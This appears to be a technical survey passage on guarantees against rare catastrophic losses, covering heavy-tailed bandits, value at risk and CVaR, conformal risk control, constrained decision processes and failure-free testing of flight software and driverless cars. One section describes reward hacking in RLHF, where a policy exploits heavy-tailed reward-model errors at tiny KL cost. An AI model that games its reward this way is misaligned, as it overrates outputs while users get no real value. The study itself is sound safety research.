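D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

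If two distributions have a small KL divergence, a learner needs many samples to tell them apart. Adding a tiny probability of an enormous reward to an inferior action can make it the best action while barely changing its distribution, as measured by KL divergence. A learner without a moment bound can never rule this out. Agrawal and colleagues give an algorithm for the case where ε and the moment bound are known, and the leading term of its regret exactly matches the lower bound. For each action, the algorithm finds the highest mean among distributions that satisfy the moment bound and are close to the data in KL divergence. The resulting confidence intervals lie inside those of the truncated mean but take more computation.

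The results for linear bandits changed in 2025. A linear bandit describes each action by d numerical features and takes the expected reward to be a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The best earlier upper bound on regret was of order d T^(1/(1+ε)), and several papers treated it as optimal because an earlier lower bound had the same form. Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, point out that this lower bound relied on noise whose moment grows with d. For noise with a fixed moment bound they prove, up to logarithms,

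upper bound: d^((1+3ε)/(2(1+ε))) × T^(1/(1+ε))

lower bound: d^(2ε/(1+ε)) × T^(1/(1+ε))

The new upper bound and the lower bound are both d√T when the variance is finite. With 100 features and ε = 0.5, the factor in front of T^(1/(1+ε)) is about 46 in the new upper bound, 22 in the lower bound and 100 in the old upper bound. The power of T is unchanged, so the new algorithm does not remove the main effect of infinite variance.

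### When nobody knows how heavy the tails are

Most of these methods need ε, a moment bound, or both as inputs, and a developer who has seen few extreme losses has little basis for choosing them. Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023), in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, show that ignorance has a price. Suppose the learner knows ε but not u. For any two possible values u and u′, with u′ the larger, there are two problems such that every algorithm does worse on at least one of them than the usual bound allows, by a factor of order

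(u′/u)^(ε/(1+ε)²)

If the variance is finite and the possible values of the moment bound u span a factor of 10^8, the regret can exceed the usual bound by a factor of about 100. If u can take any value, this factor has no limit. If the learner knows u but not ε, the factor can be of order T^(1/16), which is only about 2.4 for a million decisions but grows without limit as T increases.

An extra assumption about the direction of the extreme values can remove the penalty. Genalti and colleagues assume that for the best action

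E[X × 1{|X| > M}] ≤ 0 for every M ≥ 0

where X is now a reward and the indicator 1{|X| > M} is 1 when |X| exceeds M and 0 otherwise. In words, the action's extreme outcomes are losses on balance. Their algorithm sets the truncation threshold from half of the data and estimates the mean from the other half, and its regret nearly matches what is possible with ε and u known. Setting M = 0 shows that the best action must not gain on average, so the assumption suits problems that record only costs.

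The running example satisfies this assumption, because its average is −4 and its only extreme outcome is a loss. For a million decisions and δ = 5%, a typical sample gives a threshold of about 170 and an upper limit of about 1.01 on the average reward. This limit is correct and looks precise, but it doesn't reflect the catastrophes. The algorithm needs an upper limit on the reward so that it doesn't overlook a good action, but a safety case needs a lower limit, which the assumption doesn't help to establish.

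Tamás and colleagues instead assume that rewards are symmetric about their mean. They test a candidate mean by randomly flipping the signs of the deviations from it, which leaves the distribution of the data unchanged if the candidate is right. The method needs neither ε nor a moment bound, but in the running example, symmetry would require windfalls of about 5,000,000 to be as common as catastrophes. The assumption therefore fails for rare, one-sided disasters, where a guarantee matters most.

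### Why a finite average permits trying every action

A regret bound for heavy-tailed rewards does not stop a learner from trying a disastrous action. In Robust UCB, an action without observations has an index of +∞, so the learner tries it before any action it knows to be good. Bubeck and colleagues remark that any strategy that tries every action at least once has regret of at least the sum of the gaps Δ_i. They set this term aside because it does not grow with T.

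Suppose one of the available actions always causes a catastrophe, with a loss of 5,000,000. Its gap is finite, so the regret bound is still finite and sublinear. The moment condition may not exclude the action either. The median-of-means version of the condition limits only the spread of losses around each action's mean, and this action has no spread because its loss is always the same.

The version that uses Catoni's estimator is worse in this respect. It needs a minimum number of observations before the estimate is valid, so it tries each action at least 8 ln T times, however bad the results. Over a million decisions, that is about 110 trials per action, and the trials of the disastrous action would produce a loss of about 550 million. The theorem's bound allows this loss because it grows only logarithmically with T.

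This is possible in the bandit model because each action's reward distribution stays the same, whatever happened before. A learner with a long enough horizon can always shrink the effect of an early loss on its average, as in the trap-free processes in the last section. A learner facing unbounded losses needs some other protection, such as the option to abstain.

### Heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward

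The property that makes rare payoffs hard to detect, a large change in the mean for a tiny change in the distribution, also affects how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's judgements of outputs, then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model has errors, they usually maximise

E[U] − β D(π‖π₀)

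where U is the learned reward, π is the trained model, π₀ is the base model it started from and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is meant to keep the trained model close to the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes a KL-regularised objective of this kind as what modern pipelines optimise.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection can fail. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the reward model's error. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any average reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence from the base model, however small, some policy reaches that reward within the limit. If V is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from X, the average learned reward can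 grow without bound while the average true value approaches a level no higher than the base model's.

The proof takes the rare outputs with a reward above some large t and raises their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. If q(t) is the probability of such outputs under the base model, the KL cost is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1/q(t))

With c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence is about 10 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) if q(t) = e^(−t), which is light-tailed. If q(t) = t^(−3), which is heavy-tailed, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats and shrinks further as t grows. In the heavy-tailed case, the trained model would behave almost exactly like the base model, except that once in 100,000 outputs it would produce something the reward model hugely overrates.

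Kwa and colleagues show that the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided that V and the error X are light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. Independence is a strong condition, and they think it fails in practice. In one of their counterexamples, V has a standard normal distribution and the error is large only when V is between −1 and 1. Selecting for higher and higher U then favors mediocre outputs with large errors, so the average of V goes to zero even though the error is light-tailed.

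The theorem shows that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed β, reward and divergence will more likely grow together, which may still allow real improvement. They think the failure is more likely when developers cap the divergence at a target value, because a policy at the cap can still raise its reward by making rare errors more extreme.

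They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores on random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama 7B chat model. Starling's scores on 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for adversarial text that Starling would rate highly, but found only modest rewards on extremely improbable sequences. A policy that used the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

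This is fair evidence that these two models were not vulnerable in this way, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. It also means heavy tails cannot easily explain the decline in true quality seen in earlier experiments that optimised too hard against a reward model. Kwa and colleagues attribute that decline to dependence between error and true value.

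Later work changes the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) × ln Σ Q(x)(P(x)/Q(x))^α

which penalises a large increase in the probability of a rare output much more heavily. In the heavy-tailed case above, where the KL cost was 0.0003, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 18. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the rise in learned reward when the probability of a reward beyond t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), for some positive θ and K. This covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws such as t^(−3). They also show that best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates n answers and the reward model picks one, raises the average reward by at most about (ln n)^(1/θ) under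 this condition and an assumption about how reward relates to output.

These results limit how far the learned reward can inflate, but they do not guarantee that the true value improves. To test whether it does, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. Open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers made the tails heavier by raising the size of each reward to a power of up to 10. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's score did not rise consistently with the training reward. The two agreed better under higher-order Rényi penalties, both in these runs and in others where the extreme rewards came from adversarial text. The experiments support the proposed mechanism but do not show how often it occurs in ordinary training.

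Developers could also cap the reward, which guarantees that it is light-tailed. Capping is safe when the extreme values are errors, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it introduces a new error when those values are real. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses. If a developer capped each loss in the running example at 100, the system would appear to gain 0.9999 per decision.

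## Choosing what to promise instead of a good average

Even an exact average omits much of what a system's owner needs to know. A system that loses exactly 4 on every decision has the same expected total as the running example, but its owner would notice the losses within minutes and switch it off. The owner in the running example may see only profit. A guarantee can instead bound other quantities, which differ in how much data is needed to estimate them and in what they leave out.

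### The chance of a catastrophe and the quantile

The expected total can be estimated from fairly few observations if each observation can be a whole deployment. The total for one deployment has a standard deviation of about 5 million, so the average over 25 deployments has a standard error of about 1 million, or 1 per decision.

In the running example, the probability of at least one catastrophe over the horizon is 63%, and estimating it from 100 deployments would give a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The probability is the same whether a catastrophe costs 5 million or 50 million, and whether an unlucky deployment has one catastrophe or eight. It also excludes ordinary value, so a system that never acts gets a perfect score of zero.

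A quantile brings the size of the loss back in. With X for the total loss of a deployment, the quantile at α is the smallest z for which

P(X ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α

Financial firms call this value at risk, or VaR. In the running example, VaR at α = 5% is 14 million, the loss from three catastrophes, because 92% of deployments have two or fewer catastrophes and 98% have three or fewer. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that limiting the quantile is equivalent to limiting the probability of a loss above a stated size.

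A quantile is easy to estimate because it doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are. With 1,000 deployments, a tester would almost always get exactly 14 million. The same property is also the quantile's main defect. If a fourth catastrophe in the same deployment cost 500 million instead of 5 million, the quantile would still be 14 million, although about 1.9% of deployments would lose more than 500 million. Sarykalin and colleagues consider this insensitivity useful when the model of the tail is poor, but warn that it can hide positions with a very small chance of an extreme loss.

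Adding up the quantiles of individual decisions can also give a misleading figure for the whole deployment. In the running example, the 5% quantile for a single decision is a gain of 1, since the chance of a catastrophe is far below 5%. A developer who added up this quantile over every decision would report a gain of a million, but the 5% quantile for the whole deployment is a loss of 14 million.

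### The average over the worst outcomes

CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average loss over the worst α share of outcomes, so it includes the losses beyond the quantile. Rockafellar and Uryasev, who introduced the term, showed that one can calculate it as

CVaR_α(X) = min over c of { c + (1/α) × E[max(X − c, 0)] }

Here c is a trial threshold. The expectation measures how far losses exceed c on average, and dividing by α spreads that excess over the worst α share. Raising c reduces the excess term but increases the c term, and the quantile is a value of c that minimises their sum.

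When losses come in steps, the worst share may include only part of a step. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev's later paper, covers such cases, and the running example is one. Only 1.9% of deployments have four or more catastrophes, so the worst 5% consists of those and another 3.1% with exactly three. Counted in catastrophes, the average is

(0.0803 + 3 × 0.0310) / 0.05 ≈ 3.47

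where 0.0803 is the contribution of the deployments with four or more. The formula gives the same answer. At c = 3 the expected excess is 0.0233, and 3 + 0.0233/0.05 = 3.47, while c = 2 and c = 4 both give more than 4. The worst 5% of deployments therefore average about 3.5 catastrophes and a total of −16.3 million.

| Worst share α | Total at the quantile | Average total over the worst share (CVaR) |
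|---|---|---|
| 10% | −9 million | −14.2 million |
| 5% | −14 million | −16.3 million |
| 1% | −19 million | −21.2 million |
| 0.1% | −24 million | −27.4 million |

If the fourth catastrophe cost 500 million, CVaR at 5% would rise from 16.3 million to about 204 million. Because CVaR is so sensitive to extreme losses, estimating it takes more data. Reaching a standard error of 1 million takes about 330 deployments for CVaR at 5% and almost 1,500 at 1%, compared with 25 for the expected total. For the same reason, Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR may do worse than the quantile on new data if the tail model is wrong. CVaR also doesn't measure outcomes outside the worst share, so a guarantee on it usually needs a second figure for ordinary performance.

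A CVaR guarantee depends on whether the outcomes are single decisions or whole deployments. In the running example, the CVaR at 5% for one decision is a loss of 99, because a one-in-a-million catastrophe makes up one part in 50,000 of the worst 5%. Added up over the deployment, this is 99 million, six times the CVaR of the total. Adding CVaRs at least errs on the side of caution, whereas adding quantiles made a loss look like a gain.

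CVaR at level α also equals the expected loss after the worst change in probabilities that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. A bound on CVaR at 5% therefore also bounds the expected loss under any distribution shift that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely in deployment as in testing. It does not cover outcomes that had zero probability in testing.

At α = 100%, CVaR is the expected loss, and as α goes to zero it approaches the worst possible loss. In the running example, the worst case is a catastrophe at every decision, which has a probability of 10^−6,000,000 and gives a total of about −5 trillion. A worst-case bound instead covers every input in a set S. If S includes an input that causes a catastrophe, the bound on the loss from one decision is at least 4,999,999. If S excludes all such inputs, the bound is a gain of 1. The bound therefore depends almost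 entirely on the choice of S, and it doesn't limit the harm from inputs outside S. Sampling cannot establish such a bound, because an untested input may always be worse. That requires a proof covering all of S, and the methods for such proofs belong with the search for failures.

### What it costs to learn a policy with a good CVaR

In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) study a learner that plays K episodes of H steps in a process with S states and A actions. The learner is given the reward distributions but not the probabilities of moving between states under each action. X is now the total reward of an episode, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and CVaR is the average reward over the worst α share of episodes. Regret is the gap between the best possible CVaR and the CVaR of the learner's policy, summed over all episodes.

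Their lower bound rests on two actions that look alike. One yields a reward of 1 with probability 1 − α and otherwise 0, and the other does so with probability 1 − α + ε. At α = 5% and ε = 1%, the success rates are 95% and 96%, but the CVaRs are 0 and 0.2. In general the CVaRs differ by ε/α, while a learner needs about α/ε² trials to tell the actions apart. With K episodes, differences of about √(α/K) go undetected, and K choices of the wrong action cost about

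K × √(α/K) / α = √(K/α)

With more states and actions the bound becomes √(SAK/α), up to a constant.

An algorithm that aims for this rate has to track more than its current state, because a learner that has already collected enough reward to escape the worst share of outcomes can reasonably take a risk that would be unwise for one that has not. Wang and colleagues therefore add a budget to the state. The budget starts at a threshold b and falls by each reward received. The learner minimises the expected amount by which its total reward falls short of b, and picks b using the reward version of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula.

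The first regret bound for this problem came from *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bounds have improved as follows:

2022: √(S³AHK) / α

2023: √(SAK) / α, or √(SAK/α) if total rewards have a continuous distribution with density bounded away from zero

2026: √(SAK/α) + (SAHK^(1/4) + S²AH) / α, without the continuity condition

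*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) proves the last result by keeping the 2023 algorithm and changing the proof. A budget of zero is always available and has no shortfall, so the algorithm never picks a budget whose estimated shortfall exceeds α. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is no larger than its mean, and so is also at most about α. Removing the continuity assumption matters for rare catastrophes because totals that jump by 5 million at a time do not have a continuous distribution.

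With 10 states, 10 actions, 10 steps, a million episodes and α = 5%, the leading term falls from 200,000 to about 45,000. But the two remaining terms add up to about 830,000, and regret cannot exceed a million. By Chen's condition, the leading term dominates only after about 40 billion episodes.

The guarantee weakens as α shrinks. The leading term is below K only if αK exceeds SA, so the learner must go through more episodes in the worst share α than there are state-action pairs. With α at one in a million and 100 such pairs, that takes more than 100 million episodes. Wang and colleagues' claim that low CVaR regret guarantees safe exploration seems too strong, because the regret is sublinear, the process restarts after every episode, and a policy with a terrible tail can run many times before the average shortfall becomes small.

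### Conformal risk control

Some systems have a setting that makes them more cautious, such as a confidence level below which they decline to act. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a way to choose this setting, λ, from n calibration examples so that the expected loss on the next example is at most a target r. The method treats the underlying model as a black box. It picks the smallest λ for which

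(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ r

where L_i(λ) is the loss on example i and B is the largest possible loss. If no λ qualifies, it uses the most cautious setting.

Each condition has a role in the proof. Suppose someone knew the loss on the new example and chose the smallest λ that kept the average of all n + 1 losses at or below r. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability, the new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most r. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. In practice the new loss is unknown, so the method substitutes B, which must be finite. This substitution can only increase λ, and the loss must never rise with λ, so the expected loss stays at or below r. The most cautious setting must also meet the target. The share of true labels that a prediction set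 misses is one example of a suitable loss.

In the running example, suppose the system acts only when its confidence is above λ, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of B = 5 million and anything else as 0. To keep the expected cost of catastrophes to 1 per decision, which is break-even if the system acts every time, B/(n + 1) must be at most 1. This takes 5 million calibration decisions if none of them would be a catastrophe at the chosen λ, and another 5 million for each one that would. With only a million calibration decisions, the system would never act. If the limit is 0.05 per decision, which keeps the chance of any catastrophe in a deployment to 1%, the method needs 100 million calibration decisions. It can't meet any limit if losses are unbounded, however much data there is.

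These numbers are lower than the 200 million decisions that Bernstein's inequality required for a margin of 1, but the promise is weaker. The expectation is over the calibration data as well as the new example, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit, so an owner with an unlucky calibration sample may have a much worse system. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to keep the average share of tumour pixels that a model missed at or below 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the limit.

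The method cannot directly control net value, because declining an ordinary decision gives up a gain of 1 and so raises the net loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when losses can rise with λ, the expected loss may come arbitrarily close to B. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) recovers a guarantee when adding or removing one example barely changes the result. It can be used to limit the error rate among the decisions a system makes, with an allowance that depends on how far the confidence threshold moves when one example is removed. For general losses between 0 and 1, the allowance shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a similar rate. If losses span a range of 5 million and there are 5 million examples, the allowance is about 2,200 per decision, compared with a gain of 1 from an ordinary decision.

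Distribution shift weakens the guarantee even more. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound its effect by B times the sum of the total variation distances between each calibration example's distribution and the new example's. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A distance of one in a million for each of 5 million examples allows an extra loss of 25 million per decision, five times the loss from a catastrophe. They show how to correct for a shift in the inputs when its form is known. Their method also extends to quantiles, but they leave open whether it can control CVaR in the same sense.

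### Survival is a product

Where the first catastrophe ends everything, the natural quantity is the chance of surviving the whole horizon. Plaut and colleagues write μ_t for the chance of avoiding catastrophe at decision t, given that none has happened before. The chance of surviving T decisions is then

μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

The decisions need not be independent, because each factor already takes the earlier ones into account. With p_t = 1 − μ_t for the catastrophe rate at decision t, and small rates, the product is approximately

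e^−(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T)

Survival thus depends on the sum of the rates, whereas an average-case guarantee limits the sum divided by T. Suppose a learner improves steadily, so that its catastrophe rate at decision t is 0.001/√t. Its rate falls to that of the running example at decision 1,000,000 and is lower afterwards.

| Decisions so far | Current catastrophe rate | Average rate so far | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
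|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 in a million | 20 in a million | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 86% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.1 in a million | 0.2 in a million | 99.9999998% |

Suppose a learner's rate of catastrophic errors at step t is 0.001/√t. The average rate over T steps goes to zero, as a sublinear regret bound would guarantee, but the sum of the rates grows as 0.002√T, so a catastrophe becomes almost certain as T grows. Nothing the learner does later can reduce that sum. If the rate fell as 0.001/t² instead, the sum would never exceed 0.0017.

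Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's,

R_T = Π μ_t(mentor) − Π μ_t(learner)

and require that it go to zero as T grows, which is subconstant regret. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the learner's rates over T decisions must add up to less and less as the horizon gets longer. A total that merely stays constant is not enough, since a constant sum of 1 leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe at every horizon. An average rate of T^(−1.25) would do, because it gives a sum of about 0.1 for 10,000 decisions and 0.01 for 100 million. Algorithms that ask a supervisor for help can achieve subconstant regret under conditions that belong with learning during deployment.

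In a later presentation of the same work, Plaut and colleagues compare the logarithms of the two products, which is a stricter test when the mentor is unsafe. If the mentor survives with probability one in a thousand and the learner with probability one in a million, the probabilities differ by less than 0.001, but their logarithms differ by 6.9.

We can observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not μ_t itself, so testing the guarantee is as hard as estimating a tiny failure rate. The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. The product also leaves out any other reward, so if doing nothing is safe, a learner can get a perfect score without doing anything useful.

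### Reward under a safety constraint

A constrained Markov decision process keeps both quantities and counts them separately. Each decision yields a reward r_t and a safety cost c_t, and the aim is to

maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

where d is a limit that someone sets in advance. If c_t is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the running example has an expected reward of 1,000,000 and an expected cost of 1. With a limit of d = 0.01, its catastrophe rate is 100 times too high, whatever it earns. Because the chance of any catastrophe never exceeds the expected number, the limit also keeps that chance to 1%.

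A constraint on an expectation doesn't limit how the risk is spread. An owner could meet the limit by using the system from the running example in one deployment out of 100, chosen at random, and a perfectly safe system in the rest. That one deployment would still have a 63% chance of catastrophe. The constraint also doesn't account for severity unless the costs reflect it.

Checking the constraint takes as much data as estimating the catastrophe rate, and learning while satisfying it is harder. Plaut and colleagues discuss two algorithms, from 2021 and 2024, that are guaranteed to satisfy safety constraints unknown at the start. Both assume that the learner begins with a policy known to be strictly safe, restarts periodically and observes the safety costs. Observing the costs helps little when catastrophes are rare, because the cost is zero at every decision until the first disaster.

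### Whether enough gain can justify a catastrophe

One could also put everything on a single scale, with a large finite cost for a catastrophe, and maximise the expected value. For constrained Markov decision processes, the two approaches are closer than they look. Under mild conditions, the best constrained policy also maximises

E[Σ r_t] − w × E[Σ c_t]

for some price w. They differ in what stays fixed when circumstances change. If the gain per decision in the running example rose from 1 to 6, the expected total would be +1,000,000, and someone who maximised expected value would deploy the system despite the 63% chance of catastrophe. Someone with a limit of 1% would still refuse, and the implied price of a catastrophe would rise.

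The best argument for expected value is that it counts harm consistently, wherever it comes from. Almost every action has some chance of catastrophe, so a limit of zero would forbid almost everything, and any other limit draws an arbitrary line between nearly equal risks. A limit of 1% rules out a policy with a 1.01% chance of catastrophe and a huge benefit, but permits one with a 0.99% chance and almost no benefit. If a hundred firms each stay within the limit, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe can still be 63%. A limit on the harm a system causes may also ignore the harm it prevents. A diagnostic system that wrongly clears one patient in a million may catch cancer in far more patients whom doctors would have sent home, so refusing to use it can also harm patients.

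The first reason to use a constraint is that nobody knows how large a loss to assign to a catastrophe. If the loss in the running example were 50 million instead of 5 million, the break-even rate would be ten times lower, and for a death or a permanent loss of control, people may disagree by far more than a factor of ten. If a catastrophe ends the deployment, the loss includes all later gains, so no fixed figure is right for every horizon. A constraint also protects against errors in the estimated gains. A learner that searches for high rewards tends to find decisions whose rewards it overestimates, as with the reward models in the last section, and when gains and catastrophes are measured on a single scale, an overestimated gain can outweigh a real danger. Finally, the people who gain are often not the people a catastrophe harms, and adding the gains and losses together hides this.

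Expected value is most convincing when losses are finite and someone can pool them. An insurer that covered 100 independent deployments of the running example would expect to lose 400 million, with a standard deviation of 50 million, so its actual loss would usually be fairly close to the expected loss. Pooling does not help if one error can end all the deployments at once or do harm that money cannot repair. A constraint is better in those cases, although whoever sets the limit still has to weigh the gains against the harm.

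## What failure-free testing can show

The most direct way to check a limit on the catastrophe rate is to run the system many times and count the catastrophes. If the system meets a useful limit, the count will often be zero, which proves less than one might expect.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials, each with the same catastrophe rate p. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean run would have a chance of only 5%:

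(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

The bound of 3/n applies at 95% confidence. It becomes 4.6/n at 99% and 0.7/n at 50%. The 95% means that if the true rate is above 3/n, fewer than one in 20 such tests will finish without a failure. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, which requires a prior belief about the rate to calculate.

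In the running example, a million clean decisions show only that the catastrophe rate is at most 3 in a million, so the system could still lose 14 per decision on average. The margin of 15 is narrower than the 43 that the empirical Bernstein bound gave for the same sample, because the tester now uses the fact that a catastrophe is the only possible loss. To break even, the system needs a rate of at most 2 in 10 million. Showing this takes about 15 million clean decisions, fifteen times the length of the deployment. Showing that a deployment has at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe takes about 300 million.

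Good systems can also fail such a test. A system twenty times safer than break-even would cause an average of 0.15 catastrophes in 15 million decisions, so it has about a 14% chance of causing at least one and failing. A system twice as safe as break-even fails 78% of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that a system is safe enough, but a failure is weak evidence that it is not.

### The argument over flight software

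In 1993, two papers applied this arithmetic to life-critical software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a typical requirement for aircraft control, a failure probability of 10^−9 for a 10-hour flight, or one failure in 10^10 hours on average. At that rate, the first failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy of the system running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

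Stopping at the first failure also leaves a large chance of error. Testers have to wait for the third failure to keep the risk of rejecting a system that meets the requirement at 5% and the risk of accepting one that is ten times worse at about 1%. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait is 342 years.

These times assume that the software handles about ten inputs a second and that testing runs no faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day, and each test input took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall from over a million years to 1.3 years. At the same speed, the 15 million trials of the running example would take 17 days. But someone also has to check whether each output was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

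Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

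*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports diminishing returns from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, and the remaining ones are harder to find and less worth fixing. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

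Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail on the same input only about 3 times in 10^12. However, programmers tend to mishandle the same difficult inputs. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

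A developer who wants to rely on independence has to measure the rate of joint failures, which is as hard as measuring the failure rate of the whole system. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail jointly once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Anyone who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

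### What prior evidence can add

Testers rarely know nothing about a system before they test it, and a Bayesian analysis lets them use what they know. Littlewood and Strigini describe an observer's initial beliefs about the failure rate by a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, which are roughly the beliefs of someone who has already seen a failures in b hours. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

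((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

If the observer starts out treating all failure rates alike (a = 1, b = 0), this becomes

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a clean run, a system therefore has an even chance of another clean run of the same length. If we count decisions instead of hours, a system that has just made a million decisions without a catastrophe has a probability of 1/2 of making the next million without one. For that probability to be 99%, the system would need to have made 99 million clean decisions.

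Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting belief is unrealistic, so they also work out what starting belief would make a short test sufficient. Suppose the system must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours without failure. An observer whose starting belief has a = 0.11 and b = 837 could accept it. But this observer already gave the system a 46% chance before the test, so nearly all of the confidence came from the starting belief.

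Strong prior knowledge can shorten a test if it excludes most of the possible rates. If a tester knew that a system's catastrophe rate was either one in a million or one in 100 million, with equal probability, 5 million decisions without a catastrophe would make the lower rate more than 99% likely. The 3/n bound requires 300 million such decisions to establish the same rate. The shorter test is justified only if there is good evidence that no rate between the two is possible.

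Littlewood and Strigini examine where such evidence might come from, starting with a developer's record. If n earlier products all met the target, and the observer started with no opinion about the development method, the probability that the next one will meet it is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If ten out of ten earlier products met their target, the formula gives a 92% chance that the new one will too, which leaves an 8% chance that it misses the target by an unknown amount. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that the old ones met the target, which few developers can show when the target is a very low failure rate. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini do not expect it to close a gap of several orders of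 magnitude.

This argument convincingly rules out claiming 10^−9 from testing, but not using software in dangerous settings. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear plants that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can support that figure with about 30,000 failure-free trials, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

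### How far a driverless car must drive

Driverless cars face the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many test miles it would take to show that such cars are safe. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula for clean trials, with each mile as a trial, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

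Kalra and Paddock describe 275 million miles as a lower bound, since real cars will have failures. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three fatalities over that distance and would have only a 5% chance of finishing without one. To have an 80% chance, it would have to be about 13 times safer than human drivers.

Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the lower rate of the cars, the required distance is

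n = λ₁ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where z₁ = 1.645 for 95% confidence and z₂ = 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The difference between the two rates enters as a square, so small improvements are very expensive to prove. For cars that are 20% safer than human drivers, the distance is about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. For cars that are 5% safer, it is 215 billion.

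Less serious outcomes are more common, so testing for them takes much less driving. Without any failures, 3.9 million miles would be enough to show a rate of reported injuries no higher than that of human drivers, and 1.6 million would be enough for reported crashes.

### The evidence by mid-2026

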